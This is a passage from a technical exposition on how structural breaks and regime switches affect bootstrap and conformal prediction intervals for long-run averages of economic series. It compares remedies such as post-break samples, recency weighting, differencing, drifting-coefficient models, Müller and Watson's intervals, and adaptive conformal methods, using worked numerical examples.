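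The later version of Granger and Hyung's paper, *Occasional structural breaks and long memory*, compares breaks and long memory as explanations for the persistence of absolute returns on the S&P 500. The model with occasional breaks fitted only marginally better than the long-memory model. The choice between them affects any interval for average volatility. Chudý and colleagues, for example, built their intervals from half-differenced squared returns, which treats the persistence as long memory.

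### Recurrent regimes

Recessions are temporary and recurring. In a regime-switching model, the economy moves between states such as expansion and recession with fixed probabilities. The series is stationary even though its mean changes with the state, because the unconditional probability of each state is the same at every date. Diebold and Inoue's switching design is one such model.

A sample that contains many switches is therefore representative of the future, and a block bootstrap can have nearly the right coverage on average. Suppose that expansions last 20 quarters on average and recessions last four, that growth is two units lower in recessions, and that the noise is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The economy is then in recession a sixth of the time. Percentiles of the resampled values for a single quarter give an interval from 2.59 below the expansion mean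 to 1.56 above it, which contains growth in 90% of all quarters.

Coverage depends on the current state, however:

| Current state | Chance of recession next quarter | Coverage next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 5% | 92% |
| Recession | 75% | 78% |
| Average over all quarters | 17% | 90% |

In a recession, almost all the misses fall below the interval, and they cluster because recessions last several quarters. A policymaker who checks the interval over thirty years would find nothing wrong, although it fails most often when downside forecasts matter most.

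The current state matters much less for long-run averages. In the example, starting in a recession lowers the expected average of the next 40 quarters by 0.12 compared with starting in an expansion, while the correct half-width of the interval is 0.53. The usual loss of dependence where blocks join is a larger problem. With geometric blocks of expected length 10, some recessions end early because a new block begins, so their average length falls from 4 quarters to 3.2. Expansions shorten from 20 quarters to 16. This lowers the long-run variance by 17%, which reduces the coverage of a nominal 90% interval for a distant average to about 87%.

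All of this depends on the sample containing many switches. If the chance of staying in the same state is 99% each quarter, a sample of 319 quarters contains about three switches on average and has a 4% chance of containing none. One state may then fill most of the sample by luck, which pulls the sample mean toward that state's mean. The current state also tends to last well into the forecast period. If the two means are d apart and the states are equally common in the long run, the expected average of the next 40 quarters lies 0.34d from the overall mean, on the side of the current state. A forecaster with one sample cannot tell such a series from one with a few structural breaks.

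Diebold and Inoue's simulations show the same dependence on the number of switches. When each state had a 95% chance of continuing into the next period, the test falsely rejected short memory in 48% of trials with 300 observations but only 17% with 4,000. The rate fell because a longer sample contains enough switches to show that the series always returns to the same two means.

Modelling the switches explicitly would make the interval respond to the current state, but would not guarantee a better forecast. Diebold and Inoue cite work by Clements and Krolzig in which fixed-coefficient autoregressions often forecast better in finite samples than regime-switching models, even when the data came from one. The switching model has more parameters, and a few recessions provide too little data to estimate them well.

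### A break after the forecast date

Resampling can only recombine past data, so if the mean or volatility moves to a level not seen in the sample, no choice of block length will produce an interval that accounts for the change.

If the data are again independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a stable mean throughout the sample, the nominal 90% interval for the average of the next 20 quarters correctly extends 0.37 either side. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation ten quarters into the forecast period, the expected average rises by 0.5 and coverage falls to 28%. The displacement was the same in the earlier example of a past break, but fixed blocks covered 80% there because the break in the sample widened the interval.

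A change in volatility has the same effect. A forecaster whose sample starts after the Great Moderation began avoids intervals that are too wide for the calm period, but those intervals will be too narrow if high volatility returns. If the standard deviation doubles, a correct 90% interval for the calm period covers only 59% of outcomes. An interval based on the full sample then covers 81%, because that sample includes the earlier turbulence.

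Intervals based on past forecast errors face the same problem, since they assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Rossi compares US growth with three-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Federal Reserve's staff and a survey of professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, then badly underestimated the recession. An interval built from the errors of those four years would have been narrow just before the largest errors.

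Forecast errors can also change sign. Two-quarter-ahead forecasts of US inflation were too low between 1970 and 1980 and then too high for two decades. A forecaster in 1981 who added the percentiles of the previous decade's errors to a new forecast would have shifted the interval upwards as the forecasts became too high.

Rossi also warns that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. The one-quarter interval in the first example fits this, since its coverage stayed at 90% after a shift of a full standard deviation.

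A break in the sample gives some protection against a later break, but only if the later one returns the series to its old conditions. Suppose the mean rose by 1 at the midpoint of the sample. The fixed-block interval for the average over the next 20 quarters is then centred 0.5 below the current mean and extends 0.69 either side. If the mean falls back to its old level halfway through the forecast period, the expected average is exactly at the centre, and the interval covers more than 99% of outcomes. If the mean instead rises by another 1 halfway through, the expected average is 1 above the centre, and coverage is 8%.

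## What can be done when a series has broken or may break again?

After a break, a forecaster can correct the interval by centring it on the new mean and estimating its spread from current conditions. The data contain no evidence of a future break, so the interval has to be wider to protect against one. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below use the earlier example of independent noise with variance 1 whose mean shifts by 1.

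### Using only the data after the break

The simplest repair is to drop the old data:

1. Estimate the date of the break.
2. Discard everything before it.
3. Choose a new block length for the shorter sample and resample what remains.
4. Multiply the width by √(1 + m/n), where m is the horizon and n is the number of quarters left, because the estimated mean now rests on fewer observations.

With 319 quarters and a shift at the midpoint, stationary bootstrap intervals built from the full sample cover only about 11% of 100-quarter averages. If the forecaster knows the break date and the noise variance, these steps bring coverage back to 90%. The table gives the resulting half-widths of the 90% intervals in the example, and its last two columns apply the block-length formulas to the autoregression with coefficient 0.7.

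| Quarters since the break | Half-width, 20-quarter average | Half-width, 100-quarter average | Blocks that fit side by side | Typical error of the long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 319 (no break) | 0.38 | 0.19 | 21 | 31% |
| 160 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 13 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 8 | 49% |
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 4 or 5 | 67% |

As the sample shrinks, the intervals widen slowly, but the variance estimate soon becomes unreliable. Percentile estimates also become less reliable. With 32 independent observations, the true probability of a value below the estimated 5th percentile varies between samples with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 319 observations.

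If only the mean changed, the old data are still useful for estimating the spread. The forecaster can subtract each segment's mean, resample the deviations from the whole sample, and centre the result on the latest mean. This is a special case of the procedure that Karmakar and colleagues use for forecasts with many predictors. That procedure applies the steps of kernel-boot to regression residuals, and its predictors can include a variable that marks the period after the break.

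The break date is itself an estimate, and when it is uncertain, it is better to discard too many observations than too few. Suppose the break came 32 quarters ago. A forecaster who dates it ten quarters too early keeps ten old observations among 42, which moves the centre of the interval by 0.24 and gives it a mean squared error of 0.081. Dating the break ten quarters too late leaves only 22 observations, but the mean squared error is 0.045.

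A forecaster can also average over the uncertainty:

1. Give each candidate break date, and the possibility of no break, a weight that reflects how well it fits the data.
2. For each artificial series, draw a date according to the weights.
3. Resample only the data after that date, allowing for the error in their mean.
4. Take percentiles of all the artificial outcomes together.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the mean of a series rose by 1 about 32 quarters ago. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a 90% interval of −0.20 to 1.37 for the average of the next 20 quarters, measured from the old mean. The interval would be 0.53 to 1.47 if the forecaster were certain of the break, and −0.28 to 0.48 if certain there was none. The averaged interval is much wider than either because it has to cover both possibilities.

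Changes in volatility make the choice of sample matter even more. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) imagines a forecaster in 1946 who uses US data from 1901 onwards to predict average growth in GDP per person over the next 46 years. The 67% interval is 0.1% to 3.7% a year. With the much lower volatility of the post-war decades, it would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Actual growth was 2.1%.

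Forecasters today must also choose whether to keep data from before a break. Müller and Watson's 90% interval for average growth over the ten years after 2014 is 0.3% to 3.7% when the data start in 1947, and −1.4% to 6.2% when they start in 1901. Dropping the early data means assuming that pre-war volatility will not return. Müller and Watson point out that many forecasters in 1946 expected the growth patterns of the 1930s to come back, so an interval as wide as the second would have seemed more plausible then than it does now.

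### Giving recent data more weight

If a series changes gradually, there is no date at which to cut it. The local block bootstrap of Paparoditis and Politis instead fills each stretch of the artificial series with a block that starts near the same position in the data. For example, the block for quarters 101 to 110 might start anywhere between quarters 81 and 121. The artificial series then drifts in the same way as the original.

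This works for confidence intervals, but Das and Politis (2017), in *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series*, write that it is unclear whether or how it can produce prediction intervals. Filling a future position such as quarter 330 would require data from around that quarter, and the sample contains none.

A forecaster could instead draw all future blocks from the sample, giving older starting points a lower probability. If the weight falls by 2% per quarter, the effective sample size never exceeds about 99 observations, by a formula Oancea gives for such weights. A shift that happened 160 quarters ago then moves the centre of the interval by only 0.04, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. A shift 32 quarters ago still moves it by 0.52, because more than half of the weight lies on older data. If there was no break, the smaller effective sample should make the interval for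 a 100-quarter average 24% wider.

Das and Politis construct intervals for the next value of a slowly changing series by modelling it as a smooth mean plus a smooth volatility multiplied by a stationary series. Their procedure has five steps:

1. At each date, estimate the mean and the volatility from nearby data, using only observations up to that date.
2. Subtract the mean from each observation and divide by the volatility.
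3. Fit an autoregression to the result and collect its shocks.
4. Resample the shocks, rebuild an artificial series with the estimated mean and volatility, and repeat all the estimates on it.
5. Forecast the next artificial value, record the error, repeat many times, and add the percentiles of the errors to the real forecast.

Step 1 uses only past data because a forecaster at the end of the sample has nothing else. Smoothing in both directions earlier in the sample would make those residuals behave differently from the next one. Step 4 draws shocks one at a time. Das and Politis name the stationary bootstrap as another way to resample the standardized series, and it would be better for forecasting a long-run average.

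The method's nominal 90% intervals had coverage of 83% to 92% on 250 simulated series of 1,000 observations around a slow wave, depending on the smoothing. Fitting a local straight line instead of a local average helped, and so did leaving each observation out of its own fit. With nonlinear errors, coverage was only 81% to 86%.

They also made 62 successive predictions of an oxygen-isotope record from a stalagmite in Oman, a proxy for monsoon rainfall. The same intervals covered between 78% and 87% of the observed values. A version that models the whole changing distribution, instead of only its mean and volatility, covered 90% with its best form of smoothing, but the standard error with 62 trials is about four percentage points.

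One variant of that second approach uses only the latest stretch of data to estimate the distribution. Das and Politis note that breaks and outliers before this stretch don't affect the forecast. But the stretch itself has to be stable. If it covers 40 equally weighted quarters and the mean shifted ten quarters ago, the centre of the interval misses 75% of the shift. All of these intervals are for one step ahead, and no coverage results exist for long-run averages.

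### Differencing before resampling

Full differencing turns a permanent shift in the mean into a single large change. Chudý and colleagues apply it to persistent series, so the simulated paths start from recent values, which deals with a past break. The method also allows for future breaks, because a resampled path can contain that large change once, several times or not at all.

Resampling changes makes the prediction interval much too wide when the series is not persistent. In the example, each change is the difference between two independent shocks, so changes in the data cancel out and the series returns to its mean. In the artificial series, each join between blocks separates changes that would have cancelled, so the simulated level wanders. With an expected block length of 10, the 90% interval for the average of the next 20 quarters extends about 2.5 on either side, compared with 0.37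 when the mean is known, and covers about 99% of outcomes.

Half differencing turns a shift of 1 into a change of 1 followed by 0.5, 0.375 and so on, so the shift fades slowly instead of vanishing after one quarter, as it would with full differencing. But the intervals remain wide. Chudý and colleagues' 90% interval for ten-year US growth per person is nearly three times as wide as Müller and Watson's interval from the same post-war period.

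Half differencing is easiest to justify when the forecaster has good reason to expect long memory or repeated shifts, as with squared stock returns. For a series with one known break, discarding the data from before the break gives a narrower interval than half differencing does, with the right centre.

### Modelling the changes

Another approach is to estimate how the economy changes and to simulate further changes over the forecast period. Vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables, are the usual starting point. In the standard time-varying version, every coefficient follows its own random walk:

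1. Estimate the path of each coefficient, and of the size of the shocks, from the data.
2. Simulate further random changes in the coefficients, starting from their latest estimates.
3. Simulate future shocks, run the model forward with the changing coefficients, and take percentiles.

Step 2 widens the interval at long horizons. If the mean of the example series drifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 each quarter, the interval for a 40-quarter average has to be 54% wider than with a fixed mean.

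The drawback is the number of quantities to estimate. With four variables and two lags, the model has 36 coefficients and ten parameters for the sizes and correlations of the shocks, all of which change over time. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* reduces this burden by letting a few common factors drive all the changes. It supports this with the theoretical result that a linear model of a nonlinear economy has coefficients that appear to drift, and that the same few shocks cause all of the drift.

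Drifting coefficients are not necessarily evidence of a change in policy or economic structure. On US data, the factor model forecast better than both a constant model and the standard time-varying one. Its factors moved closely with measures of macroeconomic uncertainty and of finance's contribution to real activity.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann proposed a model in 2006 that allows for sudden breaks. Coefficients that drift a little every quarter fit such breaks poorly. As Müller and Watson describe the model, the series follows a different first-order autoregression in each regime. Each regime has its own probability of ending in any period, and when it ends, new coefficients are drawn from a common distribution. A Bayesian forecaster estimates that distribution from past regimes. Each simulated future can then stay in the current regime or switch to a new one, so the interval accounts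 for possible breaks within the forecast period.

The added width depends on how often breaks occur. The next table gives 90% intervals for the average of the next 20 quarters when the mean of the example series can shift by 1, up or down with equal probability.

| Average time between shifts | Coverage if the interval ignores future shifts | Half-width needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shifts | 90% | 0.37 |
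| 65 years | 86% | 0.42 |
| 10 years | 68% | 0.82 |

Rare breaks require little extra width, because most five-year periods contain none and the coverage target allows a large miss when one occurs. If breaks come once a decade, the interval has to be more than twice as wide.

The sample provides little evidence about which row applies. Three past breaks give only three observations of break size and a rough idea of break frequency, so the forecaster's prior assumptions largely determine the interval's width. Discrete-break models are most useful when several breaks are visible, as in the interest rates since 1947 that Pesaran and colleagues studied.

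### Allowing for unknown persistence

Müller and Watson treat the main unknown as how strongly past slow movements will continue, rather than modelling individual breaks. They build intervals for long-run averages that remain valid over a wide range of possible strengths. Their method first reduces the data to the sample mean and 12 weighted averages, whose weights follow cosine waves that complete between half a cycle and six cycles over the sample. With 65 years of data, the fastest wave has a period of about 11 years, so the averages keep slow movements and discard the business cycle.

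If the series has short memory, the 90% interval for the next m quarters is

ȳ ± 1.78 × s × √(1/m + 1/N),

where ȳ is the sample mean, N is the number of observations and s is an estimate of the long-run standard deviation from the 12 averages. The multiplier comes from a Student-t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. The term 1/N allows for the error in the sample mean, which the block bootstrap intervals leave out.

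Most economic series may be more persistent than this, so the method continues:

1. Describe persistence by a memory parameter d, which is 0 for short memory and 1 for a unit root. Negative values mean that slow periods tend to be followed by faster ones.
2. Give every d between −0.4 and 1 equal weight in advance.
3. Increase the weight of values of d that fit the 12 averages well, and reduce the others.
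4. Average the forecast distributions for all values of d by these weights and take percentiles. This is the Bayesian interval.
5. Enlarge the interval until its coverage is at least 90% for every pattern in a broader family, which also includes series with a slowly wandering mean and series with a near unit root.

The Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the chosen values of d, but not at every value. When the horizon is half the sample, its large-sample coverage falls to 81% in the worst case. Step 5 enlarges the interval to raise this minimum to 90%, and Müller and Watson choose the enlargement that adds the least expected length on average.

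A past break affects these intervals through the cosine averages. In the example of 319 quarters with a shift of 1 at the midpoint, the shift contributes about 0.45 to the size of the first average, while noise alone would typically contribute 0.06. The larger average favours large values of d, which widen the interval and move its centre towards recent data.

Müller and Watson simulated 65 years of data with random breaks and a horizon half as long. Their five designs imitate US series:

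- a shifting mean with independent noise, like productivity growth
- a shifting mean with highly persistent noise, like interest rates
- a shifting volatility, like that of output growth around the Great Moderation
- noise plus a random walk whose volatility shifts, like inflation
- the break model of Pesaran and colleagues, fitted to Treasury bill rates.

In the first four designs, breaks were either small or large and occurred on average either once a decade or once in 65 years. The table gives coverage at a nominal 90%, with the lowest figure among the versions with breaks.

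| Design | Bayesian, no breaks | Bayesian, lowest with breaks | Enlarged, no breaks | Enlarged, lowest with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity-like | 94% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Interest-rate-like | 89% | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Output-volatility-like | 94% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Inflation-like | 81% | 73% | 90% | 79% |
| Treasury bill break model | 88% | 80% | 93% | 85% |

The enlarged intervals maintain their coverage well when the mean shifts. They do worst in the inflation-like design, where large volatility breaks once a decade reduce coverage by 11 percentage points. The theory behind them assumes that volatility does not drift permanently. The simulated breaks went up and down equally often and were smaller than the fall in US output volatility after 1946, when the standard deviation of annual growth in GDP per person dropped from 7.8% before 1947 to 2.4% afterwards.

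How much the interval widens depends on the series. For average growth in GDP per person over the 25 years after 2014, the 90% interval is 0.9% to 3.0% under short memory and −0.3% to 3.0% after enlargement. The 12 averages suggest that growth has little persistence. For consumer price inflation, the 12 averages fit best with d = 0.65, and the interval is 1.4% to 5.7% under short memory and −2.6% to 6.8% after enlargement.

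Müller and Watson's 67% intervals for their ten-year forecasts were 1.1% to 3.0% for growth per person and 0.4% to 4.5% for inflation. Growth turned out to be a little under 2% and inflation about 3.0%, so both fell inside, but inflation fell outside Chudý and colleagues' 67% interval. Two outcomes are weak evidence that Müller and Watson's intervals are better, but they were also narrower than Chudý and colleagues'.

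The method relies on normal approximations, which Müller and Watson say could fail if rare catastrophes have a large effect on long averages. The choice of 12 averages is a judgement. Using 24 made the enlarged 67% intervals for 25 years 11% narrower on average, but those intervals depend on faster movements in the data, which may follow different patterns.

### Correcting the interval after misses

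A forecaster who issues intervals regularly can widen them after misses and narrow them after hits. This idea comes from conformal prediction, a way to turn any forecasting model into intervals by measuring its errors on data that it was not fitted to. The basic version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Fit a model to the earlier part of the data.
2. Forecast the later part and record the absolute errors.
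3. Sort the errors. With 100 of them and a 90% target, take the 91st smallest.
4. Add this number to the next forecast and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

Taking the 91st error instead of the 90th allows for the new error, which could fall anywhere in the ranking. Coverage is then at least 90% in samples of any size if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Breaks and serial dependence both violate this condition. The method is similar to the past-error intervals of Lee and Scholtes and has the same weakness when the future differs from the past.

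Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the miss rate used to set the next interval after every outcome. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, each hit raises this rate by 0.5 percentage points, which narrows the next interval, and each miss lowers it by 4.5 points, which widens it. Three misses in a row take the rate from 10% to below zero, which makes the next interval infinitely wide.

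This rule guarantees average coverage over time for any series, with or without breaks. The average miss rate over T forecasts differs from the target by at most (1 + 2γ)/(γT), where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05 and 319 quarters, the bound is 6.9 points, so coverage of 90% intervals must lie between about 83% and 97%. With 40 quarters, the bound is 55 points, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantee also allows long runs of misses if later hits compensate for them.

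Oancea tested seven versions one step ahead on 48 series: monthly inflation for the euro area and the 27 EU countries, 13 US macroeconomic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. Every method used the same forecasting model, a set of decision trees that Oancea trained once and never updated.

| Method | Average coverage (nominal 90%) | Lowest coverage on any series | Series with coverage below 80% |
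|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78% | 52% | 22 |
| Rolling window of recent errors | 84% | 66% | 16 |
| Conformal PID control | 83% | 66% | 20 |
| Strongly adaptive | 87% | 75% | 5 |
| Adaptive, one step size | 88% | 80% | 1 |
| Fully adaptive, several step sizes | 88% | 81% | 0 |
| Oancea's weighted method | 89% | 81% | 0 |

Split conformal prediction failed badly, partly because the model became outdated. Adjusting the miss rate recovered most of the lost coverage. The 48 series are not independent tests, however, because the inflation series all went through the 2021–23 surge.

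Oancea's method combines adaptive control with weights on past errors. An error counts for more if it is recent or if conditions at the time resembled the present, including the probable economic regime. When he removed the adaptive control, the average distance from 90% coverage rose from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Removing the preference for recent errors raised it to 3.6 points, and removing the regime weights made no difference. This last result is discouraging for attempts to correct for regime shifts by matching past periods to the current state.

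The weights did help with timing. For German and Romanian inflation during the surge, Oancea's intervals widened as soon as conditions stopped resembling the past, while the fully adaptive intervals widened only after they had missed the actual values. But his intervals were among the widest of the seven, and the strongly adaptive method did better on 39 of the 48 series under a score that penalizes both width and misses.

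The size of the adjustment is hard to choose. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, study conformal PID control, which responds to the latest miss, accumulated misses and a forecast of the next error's size. They say that after a regime change, aggressive settings restore coverage quickly but make the width oscillate, while slow settings lead to a long period of misses. In one simulation, 343 settings all had average coverage between 90.1% and 90.9% but produced different widths. Combining them gave intervals about 2% narrower than a standard setting, at nearly the same average coverage.

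A forecaster who adjusts several coverage levels separately can end up with an 80% interval that extends beyond the 90% interval. *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) prevents this by updating all the levels together under a constraint. Applied to 99 levels for US inflation from 1950 to 2025, the method produced smoother intervals that were always nested.

Adaptive methods are much less useful at long horizons, because feedback arrives late. In Oancea's tests, coverage twelve months ahead fell to 84% for his method and 79% for the strongly adaptive one. Split conformal and the rolling window, which do not adjust the miss rate, had the best scores for width and misses at this horizon. For a ten-year average, the first outcome arrives ten years after the first forecast, and successive outcomes share almost all of their quarters, so misses come in long runs.

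Two conformal methods use resampling or blocks directly. Xu and Xie's, from 2021, combines a bootstrap with errors that the forecaster keeps updating:

1. Resample the rows of outcomes and predictors many times, in blocks if the data are dependent, and fit a model to each resample.
2. For each past date, average the forecasts of the models whose resamples left that date out, and record the error.
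3. Forecast the next value with the average of the models, and add percentiles of the recorded errors.
4. When the outcome arrives, add its error to the record and drop the oldest one.

With blocks of 13 quarters from a sample of 319, a resample omits a given date about 36% of the time, so about 36 of 100 models are fitted without that date and can be used to compute its error. The method needs no separate calibration data, which matters in short samples. Step 4 lets the interval adjust to a change in volatility, but only as fast as new errors replace old ones.

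Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed the other method in 2018. It adds a candidate future value to the data, refits the model, and rearranges blocks of residuals to see whether the last residual is unusually large. The interval consists of the candidates for which it is not. As Liu and colleagues point out, guarantees for dependent data require assumptions about the errors. Oancea left bootstrap ensembles out of his comparison because fitting many models takes a lot of computation, but he considers combining them with his weights the most promising next step.

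### Past breaks and future breaks

| Remedy | Effect on a past break | Effect on a future break |
|---|---|---|
| Data after the break only | Corrects the centre and the volatility if the date is right | None |
| More weight on recent data | Corrects them gradually | None |
| Differencing | Starts from the latest level | Allows shifts like those in the sample, often with far too much width |
| Drifting coefficients | Follow the change with a delay | Allow gradual change |
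| Model with discrete breaks | Estimates the current regime | Allows sudden breaks like earlier ones |
| Müller and Watson's intervals | Move towards recent data and widen | Allow slow drift and moderate shifts in the mean |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Widens after misses | Widens only after the break has caused misses, and too late for long horizons |

A forecaster can account for both past and future breaks in one interval. Suppose the mean of the example series shifted 160 quarters ago and may shift again, on average once in 65 years. Using only the data since the shift and simulating further shifts gives a 90% interval for the next 20 quarters that extends about 0.44 on either side. The stationary bootstrap interval from the full sample extends 0.71 on either side, yet its coverage is only about 80% even if no further shift occurs. The narrower interval depends on an assumed rate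 and size of future breaks, which the forecaster should state alongside it.
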